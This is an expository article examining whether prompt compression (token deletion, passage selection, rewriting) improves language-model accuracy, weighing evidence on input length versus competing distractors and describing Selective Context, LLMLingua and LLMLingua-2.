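# Whether removing tokens from long prompts makes language models more reliable

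## How removing tokens could raise or lower accuracy

Prompt compression means shortening a language model's input before the model reads it. Developers mostly do it to save money and time, but some researchers also claim that a model often answers more accurately from the shortened text than from the full one. *Thinking as Compression* (2026), for example, reports that compressed inputs beat full inputs in many of its question-answering tests, and explains that redundant or distracting text makes answers worse. If this holds widely, deleting three quarters of a document would make a model more reliable as well as cheaper to run. That would be surprising, because the deleted text might have contained the answer, and the remaining text is no more informative than it was before.

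A language model reads text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Its context window is all the text it can refer to while writing an answer, including the answer itself. Anthropic's developer page *Context windows* compares the window to working memory, in contrast to the much larger body of text used in training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how windows grew quickly from 4,000 tokens to 128,000, then to 1 million and even 10 million. About a million is now normal for the strongest models; the specification in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 1,050,000.

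The user's question takes up very little of such a window. A retrieval system adds documents that might hold the answer, and a developer adds worked examples of good responses. With an AI agent, a model that works through a task by calling tools such as a search engine or a code runner, every message, response and tool result stays in the window and is fed back in at the next step. Most of this text is irrelevant to the current question. In MuSiQue, a common test set whose questions each need two to four facts, about nine in ten of the supplied paragraphs are included only as distractors.

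Evidence is the part of the input needed for a correct answer, and a distractor is any other part that can draw the model away from the evidence. *PC-SubMax* (2026) lists three problems with long prompts: the computation required for standard attention grows with the square of the input length, distractors can impair reasoning, and models use evidence less well when it is in the middle of the input than when it is near either end. A method can fix one of these problems without fixing the other two.

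### Three ways to shorten a prompt

Jha, Erdogan and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Prompt Compression Methods for Long Context Inference*, sort the methods that edit text directly into three kinds. An invented passage shows the difference:

> The council approved the Harlow Ford bridge in 1961, but it did not open to traffic until 1968. Shopkeepers on the north bank complained about the noise for years afterwards.

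| Kind | Name in the papers | What the model receives | Words left (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token deletion | token pruning | council approved Harlow Ford bridge 1961, not open traffic until 1968. Shopkeepers north bank complained noise years | 17 |
| Passage selection | extractive compression | The council approved the Harlow Ford bridge in 1961, but it did not open to traffic until 1968. | 18 |
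| Rewriting | abstractive compression | The Harlow Ford bridge, approved in 1961, opened in 1968. | 10 |

The usual measure of how much a method shortens a prompt is the compression ratio, the original length divided by the compressed length. Measured in words instead of tokens, the ratio is 3x for the rewriting above and a little under 2x for the other two.

Token deletion drops single tokens or words and keeps the rest in order. It can shorten every sentence without removing any entirely, which suits tasks that need a little information from every part of the prompt. But it breaks the grammar, and Jha and colleagues suspect that this is why such methods did poorly in their tests. In the bridge example, if the compressor also drops "approved", "not" and "until", the model gets "bridge 1961, open traffic 1968", which leaves unclear which year belongs to which event. Passage selection leaves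 the grammar intact but keeps or drops each passage whole, and here it has dropped the shopkeepers. Rewriting gives the shortest and most readable text, but a model has to write it, and Jha and colleagues warn that a small summarizing model may leave out crucial facts or make some up.

Keeping the first sentence helps only if the user wants to know the opening date. A question-aware compressor uses the question to select what to remove, so it would have kept the second sentence for a user who asked who complained. A question-blind compressor has to predict what will matter without the question, but it can run once per document and store the result, whereas a question-aware one must run again for every question.

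### Why an ideal reader would gain nothing

Information theory has a result that seems to settle the matter against compression. Let X be the full input, Y the correct answer and t(X) whatever is left after processing. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The data-processing inequality, as Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, write it, is

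I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Processing a text cannot increase the information it contains about the answer. A reader with the whole text could make the same deletions and use only what remains, so having the whole text can never leave that reader worse off.

Shannon's theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, as *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out, but language models have limited computing power. Xu and colleagues built a version of the theory without this assumption. They fix a set V of prediction methods available to the reader. The uncertainty about Y given X is the lowest average surprise that any method in V can reach, where surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. The usable information in X is the amount by which seeing X lowers that uncertainty. Processing X can increase its usable information, so the data processing inequality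 does not hold for this quantity. In their example, an encrypted message contains everything the plain text contains, yet a human reader can predict almost nothing from it until somebody decrypts it. *Data Checklist* (2024) cautions that such processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

Compression can therefore produce a real gain in accuracy, but only when the model uses its input imperfectly. The encryption example also suggests that the gain may not come from removing distractors. Decryption helps because the program does work that the reader could not do, and a compressor may likewise do work for the final model. When a rewriter merges two facts from different pages into one sentence, the final model no longer has to join them, so accuracy can rise even if the surrounding text was doing no harm.

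*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) reports that irrelevant statements lower accuracy, but *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports losses even when the filler is blank space. Removing tokens might therefore raise accuracy simply by shortening the prompt.

### When the gain outweighs the loss

Deletion has two effects on accuracy that pull in opposite directions, and a little algebra separates them. Let F be the model's accuracy on the full input. Let C be its accuracy when all the evidence survives and the distractors are gone, and N its accuracy when compression has destroyed the evidence. Let r be the probability that the evidence survives. Accuracy after compression is then rC + (1 − r)N, and compression helps when

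rC + (1 − r)N > F

which, as long as C is larger than N, is the same as

r > (F − N) / (C − N)

Suppose a model's accuracy is 0.70 on full inputs, 0.76 on clean ones and 0.20 on inputs without the evidence. Compression then raises overall accuracy only if the compressor preserves the evidence for more than 0.50/0.56, or about 89%, of questions. Accuracy rises by 6 points on average for questions that keep their evidence and falls by 50 points for those that lose it, so one loss cancels the gains from more than eight successes.

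Many questions need several facts, and losing any one of them may be enough to spoil the answer. If each fact survives with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the results are these:

| Facts needed | Chance that all survive | Accuracy after compression | Change if F = 0.70 | Change if F = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.732 | +3.2 points | −1.8 points |
| 2 | 0.9025 | 0.705 | +0.5 points | −4.5 points |
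| 3 | 0.857 | 0.680 | −2.0 points | −7.0 points |

The same compressor raises accuracy on one-fact questions and lowers it on three-fact questions. The last column assumes a model that copes better with distractors, so F rises to 0.75 while C and N stay the same. Break-even then rises to 0.982 and every row turns negative, because the model makes fewer errors that compression could fix.

This simplified picture assumes that all questions are equally hard, that the compressor removes every distractor, and that each fact survives compression independently of the others. None of these assumptions holds in practice, but measurements show the same general pattern.

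Jha and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo write database queries from a description of the tables, and used passage selection to drop the tables that looked irrelevant. As compression rose from 1.62x to 4.29x, accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.56 over all queries and from 0.63 to 0.37 on queries that join several tables.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant but Incomplete*, measured something very close to r. They ran Beaver, a question-aware passage selector, at about 3.3x compression and counted how often it kept every annotated paragraph of evidence. On three sets of multi-fact questions, it did so 61% (HotpotQA), 31% (2WikiMultiHopQA) and 27% (MuSiQue) of the time, well below 89%. These figures are approximate, since a paragraph counts as kept if a retained chunk contains at least half of its content words. In one of their examples, a model has to connect the name Tim DuBois with McDonald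 County. The compressor kept a passage about DuBois and a sentence placing Southwest City in McDonald County, since each looked relevant when scored alone, but it deleted the fact that DuBois was born in Southwest City, which was needed to connect them.

How much such a loss lowers accuracy depends on N, which varies widely between models. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, Hu and colleagues found accuracies between 0.10 and 0.29 on questions where compression had split the evidence, compared with 0.44 to 0.60 when both supporting paragraphs were present. The 0.20 in the worked example is therefore reasonable for a small model. The gap was smaller for GPT-5.5, which scored 0.775 on the affected MuSiQue questions with incomplete evidence and 0.863 with both paragraphs. Restoring the missing paragraphs did not change its average accuracy across a set of 184 HotpotQA questions, which included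 unaffected ones.

When N is high, compression can lose the evidence more often without lowering accuracy. With F and C as in the example and the evidence surviving 61% of the time, compression breaks even once the model can answer about 61% of questions without the complete evidence. That isn't much of a success, though, because a benchmark hardly tests how the model uses its input if the model does nearly as well without the evidence. The simplest safeguard is to ask the questions with no documents attached, as *Thinking as Compression* does in one of its comparisons, to measure how many the model can answer from training alone.

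Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) show the effect of model quality most clearly in *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral*. They compressed the documents for 500 HotpotQA questions with a passage selector trained on that same dataset, then gave the same compressed text to 20 models. The model with the lowest score on the full documents gained 23.8 points, while the one with the highest lost 0.2. The other compressors they tested also narrowed the gap between the strongest and weakest models, some by more and some by much less.

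Averages of this kind also hide how many answers changed in each direction. Over the 20 models, compression turned a wrong answer into a right one in 19.1% of all cases, and it made 35.7% of the answers that had been right wrong. The mean score still rose by 7.4 points because the models had started with far more wrong answers than right ones. Panthi and Abdelfattah do not claim to know why any particular answer changed.

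### What counts as reliable

Most of the evidence about compression concerns average accuracy, which is only part of what people ordinarily mean by reliability. Average accuracy here is either the share of questions a model gets right or a score for how much its wording overlaps with a reference answer.

Reliability also depends on whether accuracy varies with the position of the evidence. A model that scores 80% wherever the evidence is could have the same average as one that scores 95% when it is near the start and 65% when it is in the middle, but only the first is predictable for someone who doesn't know where in the document the answer is. Compression does not necessarily change how much accuracy depends on position. Token deletion keeps the original order, so evidence from halfway through a document will still be roughly halfway through, with less text around it. A method that also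 moves the best passages to the front changes both their position and the text around them, and either change could explain a gain in accuracy.

Accuracy scores can completely miss unsupported statements, which are claims in an answer that nothing in the input backs up. GPT-5.5's correct MuSiQue answers count as successes even when a necessary paragraph was missing. Hu and colleagues checked 40 flagged cases by hand and found that the missing paragraph was necessary in 38. The model presumably filled the gap from training or guessed correctly. That is harmless in a quiz about published facts. But when the question is about a private contract that training doesn't cover, filling the gap produces an invented clause, and it would be much more useful to tell the user that the text does not contain the answer.

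### Why a lower bill is a separate benefit

A compressor can cut costs without improving a single answer, and a method that improves answers may save nothing. Even the saving is less certain than it looks, because providers charge more for what a model writes than for what it reads. Johnson and Lee (2026), in *Prompt Compression in Production Task Orchestration*, give the condition for coming out ahead. If k is the compression ratio, I and O are the original numbers of input and output tokens, and p is the price of an output token relative to an input token, then the output may grow by a factor of at most

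1 + (1 − 1/k) × I / (pO)

With 2x compression, an input half as long as the output and p = 5, the break-even ratio of new to old output length is 1.05. If the answer grows by more than 5%, the extra output costs more than the compression saves.

Johnson, who works at Plexor Labs, and Lee tested this on instructions from a task-management system called PLEXOR, with 358 successful runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Compression of about 2x lowered the total cost by 27.9%, while about 5x raised it by 1.8%. With the proportions just given, input makes up one eleventh of the bill, so halving it would save less than 5%, and most of the 27.9% saving would have to come from shorter answers. The instructions were also short, typically a few hundred tokens at most. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens and an answer of 2,000, the formula implies that the output could grow sixfold before 2x compression stopped saving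 money, so longer answers are not much of a concern.

Caching is another way to cut the cost of long prompts, and it can save more than compression. A provider can store a model's processing of the beginning of a prompt and charge much less when a later prompt begins the same way. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million fresh input tokens and $0.20 per million read from the cache; OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists $8 and $0.40 for GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, a fresh prompt of 100,000 tokens costs 80 cents, and 4x compression reduces that to 20 cents. Reading the whole prompt from the cache costs 2 to 4 cents, once the customer has paid to store it in an earlier request.

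The savings from compression and caching are hard to combine. OpenAI explains that caching works only if a prompt begins with exactly the same tokens as an earlier one, but a question-aware compressor produces a different text for every question. Compressing a document that many users ask about could therefore raise the bill. Caching does not improve accuracy, because cached tokens still occupy the window, as Anthropic notes, and the model still processes any distractors among them.

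## What harms accuracy in long inputs: length or competing statements

Researchers disagree about why models are less accurate on long inputs. If length itself lowers accuracy, deleting almost anything except the evidence should help. But if the cause is a few statements that compete with the evidence, a compressor that keeps those statements could delete nine tenths of a document without improving accuracy.

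### Early experiments, 2023 to 2025

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), Shi, Chen and colleagues added one irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Maria uses an $8 bar of soap every two months, and the model must calculate the cost of a year's supply. The added sentence is about a neighbor who buys shampoo every ten months. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 gave the correct answer, $48, without that sentence. With it, the model answered $96, $192 or $960, depending on how the prompt told it to reason. The $960 answer came from mistaking the neighbor's ten months for Maria's.

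When the model wrote out its steps before answering, accuracy over the whole set fell from 95.0% to 72.4%. Part of that fall may come from the choice of problems. Shi and colleagues used only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had already solved, and accuracy on problems chosen that way tends to drop on any second attempt. But that doesn't explain why accuracy was 80.7% when the added sentence was off topic (somebody's shoe size, for instance) and 63.1% when it was on topic. Both kinds of sentence added only a few words to the prompt, so length cannot be the cause. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later controlled the distractors more precisely in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* and found that the distractors affected both the models' choice of reasoning steps and the arithmetic itself.

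In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models longer inputs, each containing a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Only one passage contained the answer, and a search system had picked the others for their similarity to the question. With 20 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo got 75.8% of questions right when the answer was in the first passage, 63.2% when it was in the last and 53.8% when it was in the tenth. It got 56.1% from memory, with no passages, which is slightly better than when the answer was in the tenth.

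This position effect became famous, but it has not held up as a general rule. When the researchers behind *HELMET* (2024) repeated the test with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, models generally did best with the most recent text, and often did better with evidence in the middle than at the start. The same experiment by Liu, Lin and colleagues contains another comparison that matters more for compression. These are the scores of the GPT-3.5-Turbo version with the larger window when the answer was in the middle, and when it was the only passage:

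| Passages | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4,419 | 50.9% |
| 20 | 2,946 | 54.1% |
| 10 | 1,476 | 61.0% |
| 1 | 156 | 88.6% |

Cutting the input from 30 passages to 10, a 3x compression, raises accuracy by about 10 points. Removing the remaining nine distractors raises it by almost 28 more, although this deletes fewer than half as many tokens. A compressor that removes most of the distractors may therefore achieve only a small part of the possible gain.

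The content of the passages also mattered, since all the models were more accurate when random Wikipedia passages replaced the similar ones. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) reported that documents related to the question but lacking the answer lowered accuracy, while adding random documents raised it by up to 35%. If adding random documents generally helped, deleting irrelevant text could make a model less accurate.

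Adding random documents to a prompt probably doesn't improve accuracy in general. Cuconasu and colleagues used small models at reduced numerical precision, asked for answers of at most five tokens, and cut every answer off at 15. Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced the gain under those conditions. They then tried newer models, formatted the prompts as the models' developers intended, and allowed 100 tokens for the answer. Scores without the random documents rose, and the benefit of adding them shrank or disappeared. Many of the original errors were answers that were malformed or cut short by the limit. Tests of compression can mislead in the same way. If a test marks correct answers wrong because of their form, compression can appear to improve a model's reading when it has only changed the form of the answers.

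In *Same Task, More Tokens*, Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) tried to vary only the length of the input. Each of their true-or-false questions depends on two facts, such as which room a person is in and what that room's floor is made of. They padded the two paragraphs containing these facts to between about 250 and 3,000 tokens. Average accuracy over five models fell from 0.92 to 0.68, where guessing would score 0.5. Some of the loss came from models giving no answer or answering "false" more often as inputs grew.

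Two results from Levy and colleagues are hard to explain by competition. Accuracy fell even when the padding was only copies of the two necessary paragraphs, so nothing in the prompt was irrelevant. Unrelated text from books also mostly reduced accuracy more than paragraphs from other questions of the same kind, the opposite of what they had expected. However, they had excluded any paragraph that mentioned the same people or places as the question, so the padding contained no rival statements (distractors that offer a different answer to the same question). The experiment therefore doesn't show how much harm rival statements do.

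*Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, July 2025) gave the decline in accuracy with length its popular name. Its authors work at Chroma, which builds retrieval software and so benefits from evidence that short inputs beat long ones. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. In one test, the model had to find the best writing advice that the narrator got from a college classmate. The input also contained distractors that were similar but wrong, such as advice from a professor or advice that the narrator no longer believed in. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the loss grew with the length of the input. Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, whereas GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one, and both count as errors. The position of the evidence made no notable difference.

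In a more realistic test, Hong and colleagues asked models 306 questions about long chat histories. Every model did much better with about 300 tokens of relevant excerpts than with the full history of about 113,000 tokens. This shows how much compressing a prompt nearly 400x can help when people who know the answers choose what to keep. The cause of the improvement is unclear because shortening the history also removed the distractors and the need to search for the relevant parts.

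### How attention divides between evidence and distractors

A language model combines information from different parts of its input through attention. At each step, each of its many attention heads gives every earlier token a score for how well it matches the current one. A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%, and a token with a larger share has more influence on what the head passes on. If s is the score of the evidence and tⱼ is the score of each other token, the evidence gets

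share = e^s / (e^s + Σⱼ e^(tⱼ))

Suppose the evidence is a single token that scores 10 and the input also contains 30,000 filler tokens that each score −3. The evidence contributes e^10, or about 22,026, and the filler contributes 30,000 × e^(−3), or about 1,494, so the evidence gets 22,026 / 23,520, or about 94%, of the attention. Adding three rival tokens that also score 10 raises the denominator to about 89,600 and cuts the evidence's share to about 25%, a far larger drop than the 30,000 filler tokens caused.

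The scores in this example are invented, and with other scores length alone can do serious harm. If the filler scored 0 instead of −3, 30,000 tokens of it would leave the evidence with 42% of the attention, and compressing the filler 4x would raise that to 75%. Even at −3, a million filler tokens would cut the share to 31%. The evidence keeps at least half of the attention among N equally scored filler tokens only if its score exceeds theirs by at least the natural logarithm of N, which is 10.3 for 30,000 tokens and 13.8 for a million. The formula therefore allows either length or competing statements to be the explanation, and only measurements on real models can show which one applies.

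### The case that length alone does harm

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (October 2025), Yufeng Du and colleagues made the main case that length itself harms accuracy. They put everything needed to solve a problem at the start of the input and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of filler in between. The problems were school arithmetic, small programming tasks, sums of three variables from a list of 50, and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

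The models were asked to recite the evidence to check that they could still find it. With essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, recited it exactly for 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems at 30,000 tokens. Its accuracy on the problems still fell by 24.2%, so finding the evidence was evidently not enough to prevent the drop.

In the next test, blank spaces, which should distract very little, replaced the essays. Llama still lost 48 points on the sums, and Mistral-7B lost 30 on arithmetic. Larger commercial models mostly did better. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on arithmetic and 1.0 on MMLU, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 on arithmetic. Claude's MMLU score, however, fell by 67.6 points to 14.6%. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the drop probably reflects missing or unusable answers more than weaker reasoning.

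In their last design, Du and colleagues used a mask to stop Llama and Mistral from attending to any of the filler, but still counted the filler tokens when numbering positions. The models therefore processed only the evidence and the question, as in the short version, but with position numbers 30,000 tokens apart. Accuracy still fell by 7.9 to 50 points, depending on the model and task. They concluded that length reduces accuracy even without distraction.

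They also tried having the model compress its own input. The model first recites the relevant text, then solves the problem from a fresh prompt that contains only the recitation. On arithmetic problems padded with 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% when there was no filler, so part of the benefit came from the extra step and not from the shorter input. For GPT-4o, on a standard set of long question-answering tasks, the gain was at most 4 points.

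### The case that rival statements do the harm

Yinuo Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes this conclusion for retrieval, the task of looking up a stated fact. In Liu's experiment, each input contains a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model has to supply the code. Liu kept the input's length and the sentence's position fixed and changed only the surrounding text. The neutral filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. The competing filler was more sentences of the same form, each giving a code for one of 51 nouns, so some gave a different code for the river. Liu also tested a masked version like the one Du and colleagues used.

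The tests covered five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy stayed between 0.96 and 1.00, even at 32,000 tokens. With competing filler, it fell to between 0.11 and 0.21 at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Three other models also handled neutral filler well up to 4,000 tokens, but OLMo-2-1B's accuracy was down to 0.91 at about 2,000.

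Competing statements caused nearly all the loss of accuracy, and sentences about other nouns did little harm. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00 when no sentence gave a second code for the river, and 0.25 to 0.52 when at least one did.

But a prompt that gives two codes for the river, with nothing to mark either as correct, has no right answer that a reader could work out. Even a perfect reader would have to guess. Liu measures loss as the logarithm of how much less probable the correct code becomes, in units called nats. If the model is nearly certain of the code in the short prompt, guessing evenly among the correct code and n rivals costs ln(n + 1) nats. On Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens, the comparison looks like this:

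| Rival statements | Cost of an even guess | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 2.24 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 2.48 |
| 4 | 1.61 | 2.71 |
| 5 | 1.79 | 3.26 |

About half of the measured loss is therefore unavoidable. At 32,768 tokens the filler contains about 50 competing statements on average, so guessing evenly among them would account for roughly 3.9 of the 4.76 nats that the model typically lost. The experiment shows convincingly that neutral text was harmless in this task, but it is weaker evidence that models fail to reject distractors they could have rejected. The arithmetic problems with an extra sentence and the writing-advice test are better evidence for that, because a careful reader could solve them.

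Liu also measured the share of attention that the evidence received, using the eight attention heads that focused on it most in the short prompt. Over 126,473 trials, the logarithm of this share explained 35 to 58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of length explained 2 to 8%. These trials ran only from 512 to 2,048 tokens, which somewhat limits how much length could explain, but the gap persisted on two models at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the evidence's share fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. If other models behave the same way, compression will not help when the evidence's share is still above such a threshold.

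These results are correlational, because Liu did not change the attention directly to see whether accuracy changed. In inputs without competing statements, the attention share explained only 2 to 10% of the variation, so most of its predictive power comes from distinguishing inputs that contain competing statements from inputs that don't.

### Why masking does not isolate length

Liu challenges Du and colleagues most directly on masking. On Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens, masking the neutral filler lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it. If length were the cause, accuracy should have fallen at least as much with the filler visible, because the input was just as long and the model had more to read.

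The likely reason is the gap in the position numbers. In training, every position from the start of a text to its end holds a token. With masking, the model gets a question at position 30,000 and almost nothing before it except some text near position 1, an arrangement that never occurred in training. If this explanation is right, the errors come from the unusual input and are weak evidence of how the model handles an ordinary long one.

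That does not dispose of length as a cause in reasoning tasks. Liu repeated the masked test on MMLU and found losses like those of Du and colleagues, then compared different kinds of filler at 4,096 tokens on Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Filler | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Visible neutral text | 57.5% |
| Masked text | 53.9% |
| Visible blank space | 36.0% |

Blank space, which Du and colleagues chose as the least distracting filler, did by far the most harm, though it did none at 2,048 tokens. Thousands of consecutive spaces are unusual, so the harm may be another reaction to strange input. The loss of 1.6 points with ordinary text is small, but Liu did not test visible text on MMLU beyond about 4,000 tokens, so these results don't show what 30,000 tokens of it would do.

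### Larger models and harder reasoning

Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, tested larger models that reason at length before they answer. They put a long extract from Shakespeare's plays in front of two kinds of problem: olympiad mathematics (IMOAnswerBench) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). The plays contain no rival answers to such problems. Accuracy nevertheless fell in nine of the ten comparisons:

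| Model | Mathematics alone | After Shakespeare | Science alone | After Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 85.1% | 82.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 84.1% | 82.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 78.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 81.6% | 78.0% |

The models reasoned less when the prompt included an extract from a play, though they did not seem confused by it. In the reasoning that Rodionov and colleagues read, the model briefly wrote that the extract was irrelevant and moved on. On the science questions, gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 3,711 tokens of reasoning with the extract and 10,762 without it. In a closer study of Qwen3-32B, most of the shortening came after the model had reached its first candidate answer, when it would otherwise have checked its work.

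A further experiment shows that the added text caused this. The researchers took reasoning that Qwen3-32B had almost finished, cut off the last 64 tokens, and let the model continue from that point, changing only the amount of Shakespeare in the prompt. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no Shakespeare, 26% with 128 tokens of it and 46% with 16,000.

They also came close to testing compression directly. After Gemma 4 31B had solved the mathematics problems with Shakespeare in its input, they told it to check everything again. Its accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays still in the input and to 71.8% with them removed, close to the 72.7% it scored on the problems alone. Qwen3.5-27B benefited less, reaching 68.5% with the plays and 69.3% without them, compared with 74.5% on the problems alone.

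Shorter reasoning does not fully explain the loss of accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues trained a small model, Olmo-3-7B, to reason at almost its normal length despite irrelevant text, but on an easier set of mathematics problems it still scored lower with the text (93.8%) than without it (96.1%). Shorter reasoning also does not always reduce accuracy, since Gemini's science score was unchanged. The plays are artificial filler, and real documents or agent histories might have a different effect.

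### What a compressor would need to delete

Deleting neutral filler may not help a model look up a fact. In the worked example with three competing statements, deleting all 30,000 filler tokens raises the evidence's share of attention only from 24.6% to 25%, while deleting the three competing statements raises it to about 94%. On hard reasoning tasks, deleting harmless text can help some models, though a strong model may gain little.

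Most question-aware compressors keep whatever looks relevant to the question, including rival statements, which look just as relevant as the evidence. In the writing-advice test, such a compressor would tend to delete the unrelated essays and keep the professor's advice. Cuconasu and colleagues found the same problem in search, where the documents that lowered accuracy were ones the retriever had ranked highly.

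Removing competing statements takes a different kind of judgment. If two passages of a contract give different payment dates, the compressor has to determine which one is in force, perhaps from the date of an amendment. If it chooses wrongly, it deletes the correct date and leaves only the wrong one. The final model then has no sign of a conflict, which it could have reported if it had the full text. Liu therefore recommends removing duplicates and resolving contradictions before shortening the input.

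An experiment could separate the two explanations by deleting the same number of tokens either from the distractors or from neutral text, while keeping all the evidence. If accuracy rises equally in both cases, the shorter length explains the gain. If it rises only when the distractors are deleted, the gain comes from removing their content. Most tests of compression compare a compressed prompt with the full one, which cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

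## Deleting predictable tokens: Selective Context, LLMLingua and LLMLingua-2

Three well-known compressors, Selective Context, LLMLingua and LLMLingua-2, delete words that seem unnecessary for following the text. They don't try to find distractors, and in their basic forms they choose which words to delete without using the question. They rely on the redundancy of language. For example, if someone asks whether you picked up the groceries, the answer "yes, I got the groceries" contains nothing useful after "yes". A model could fill in such words itself, so deleting them should do little harm. This is a good argument for deleting them to save tokens, but it gives no reason to expect better answers.

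### Selective Context: keep what is surprising

Li, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Compressing Context to Enhance Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models*, introduced Selective Context, which scores each token by its self-information. A small language model reads the text and gives each token x a probability P(x), based on the words before it. The token's self-information, in bits, is

I(x) = −log₂ P(x)

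A token with a probability of 1/2 scores 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 scores 10. Suppose a workshop notice reads "The pump must not run above 40 psi, says grumpy Dave", and the small model gives these (invented) probabilities:

| Word | Probability | Self-information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/4 | 2 |
| pump | 1/2 | 1 |
| must | 1/16 | 4 |
| not | 1/2 | 1 |
| run | 1/8 | 3 |
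| above | 1/4 | 2 |
| 40 | 1/32 | 5 |
| psi | 1/2 | 1 |
| says | 1/64 | 6 |
| grumpy | 1/1,024 | 10 |
| Dave | 1/128 | 7 |

The median score is 3 bits, and deleting every word that scores lower leaves "must run 40 says grumpy Dave", which reverses the instruction and loses the unit.

Selective Context reduces this kind of damage by grouping tokens into noun phrases before deleting anything. It scores each phrase by adding up its tokens' scores, so "40 psi" gets 6 bits, "The pump" 3 and "grumpy Dave" 17. It then deletes every phrase or ungrouped word that scores below a chosen percentile. At the 50th percentile, the notice becomes "must 40 psi says grumpy Dave". "psi" now survives because it is in the same phrase as "40", but "not" is still missing.

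Li and colleagues found that deleting phrases worked better than deleting single tokens or whole sentences. They also scored each sentence separately, because models tended to give lower scores to words later in a long text.

### LLMLingua: divide the budget, then delete in segments

*LLMLingua* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method designed for prompts made up of an instruction, worked examples and a question. Its budget controller compresses the examples most, on the assumption that they repeat one another. By default, it aims to keep 85% of the instruction and 90% of the question, and gives the examples the rest of the target length.

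A 2,000-token prompt might contain 100 tokens of instruction, 100 of question and 1,800 of examples. A 5x compression target allows 400 tokens to remain. The instruction keeps 85 and the question 90, which leaves 225 for the examples, so the examples are compressed 8x.

The controller ranks the examples by perplexity, the exponential of average self-information, and keeps the most surprising ones whole until they fill about twice their allowance, or 450 tokens here. Deleting single tokens then has to remove only about half of what is left, so most of the shortening comes from dropping whole examples.

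In the second stage, LLMLingua splits the text into segments of 100 tokens and compresses them in order. The small model scores each segment using the compressed versions of the earlier segments instead of the originals, so a word that was predictable only because of deleted text can get a higher score. In the workshop notice, "psi" might score 1 bit because earlier pages used it constantly. If the compressor has deleted it from those pages, its score might rise to 4 bits, high enough for the word to be kept.

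For the last component, alignment, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on text generated by a large one, so that the two would assign similar probabilities to words. This raised the score on their test of arithmetic problems only from 78.62 to 79.08. Scoring all the tokens in one pass, instead of segment by segment, lowered it to 72.93.

### LLMLingua-2: copy GPT-4's deletions

In *LLMLingua-2*, a later project that shares some authors with LLMLingua, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024) criticized using self-information on two grounds. A model that reads from left to right scores each word without knowing what follows, and predictability is not the same as importance. They instead used examples of good deletion to determine which words to remove.

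LLMLingua-2 gave GPT-4 transcripts of public meetings and told it to shorten them as far as possible by removing unimportant words, without changing, reordering or adding any. GPT-4 cut long transcripts far too heavily, by 21x on average in one test, so LLMLingua-2 split them into chunks of at most 512 tokens, which reduced this to 2.6x. A program then matched GPT-4's words to the original and labeled each original word "preserve" or "discard". Because GPT-4 sometimes broke the rules, LLMLingua-2 dropped the 5% of examples with the most new words and the 10% where this matching worked worst.

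A classifier trained on these labels uses the words on both sides of each word to estimate the probability that GPT-4 would have kept it. To compress a text, it keeps the words with the highest probabilities, in their original order, up to the target length. For the workshop notice, it might give "40" a probability of 0.97, "pump" and "psi" 0.90, "not" 0.85, "above" 0.80, "run" 0.70, and every other word a lower one. Keeping six words then gives "pump not run above 40 psi".

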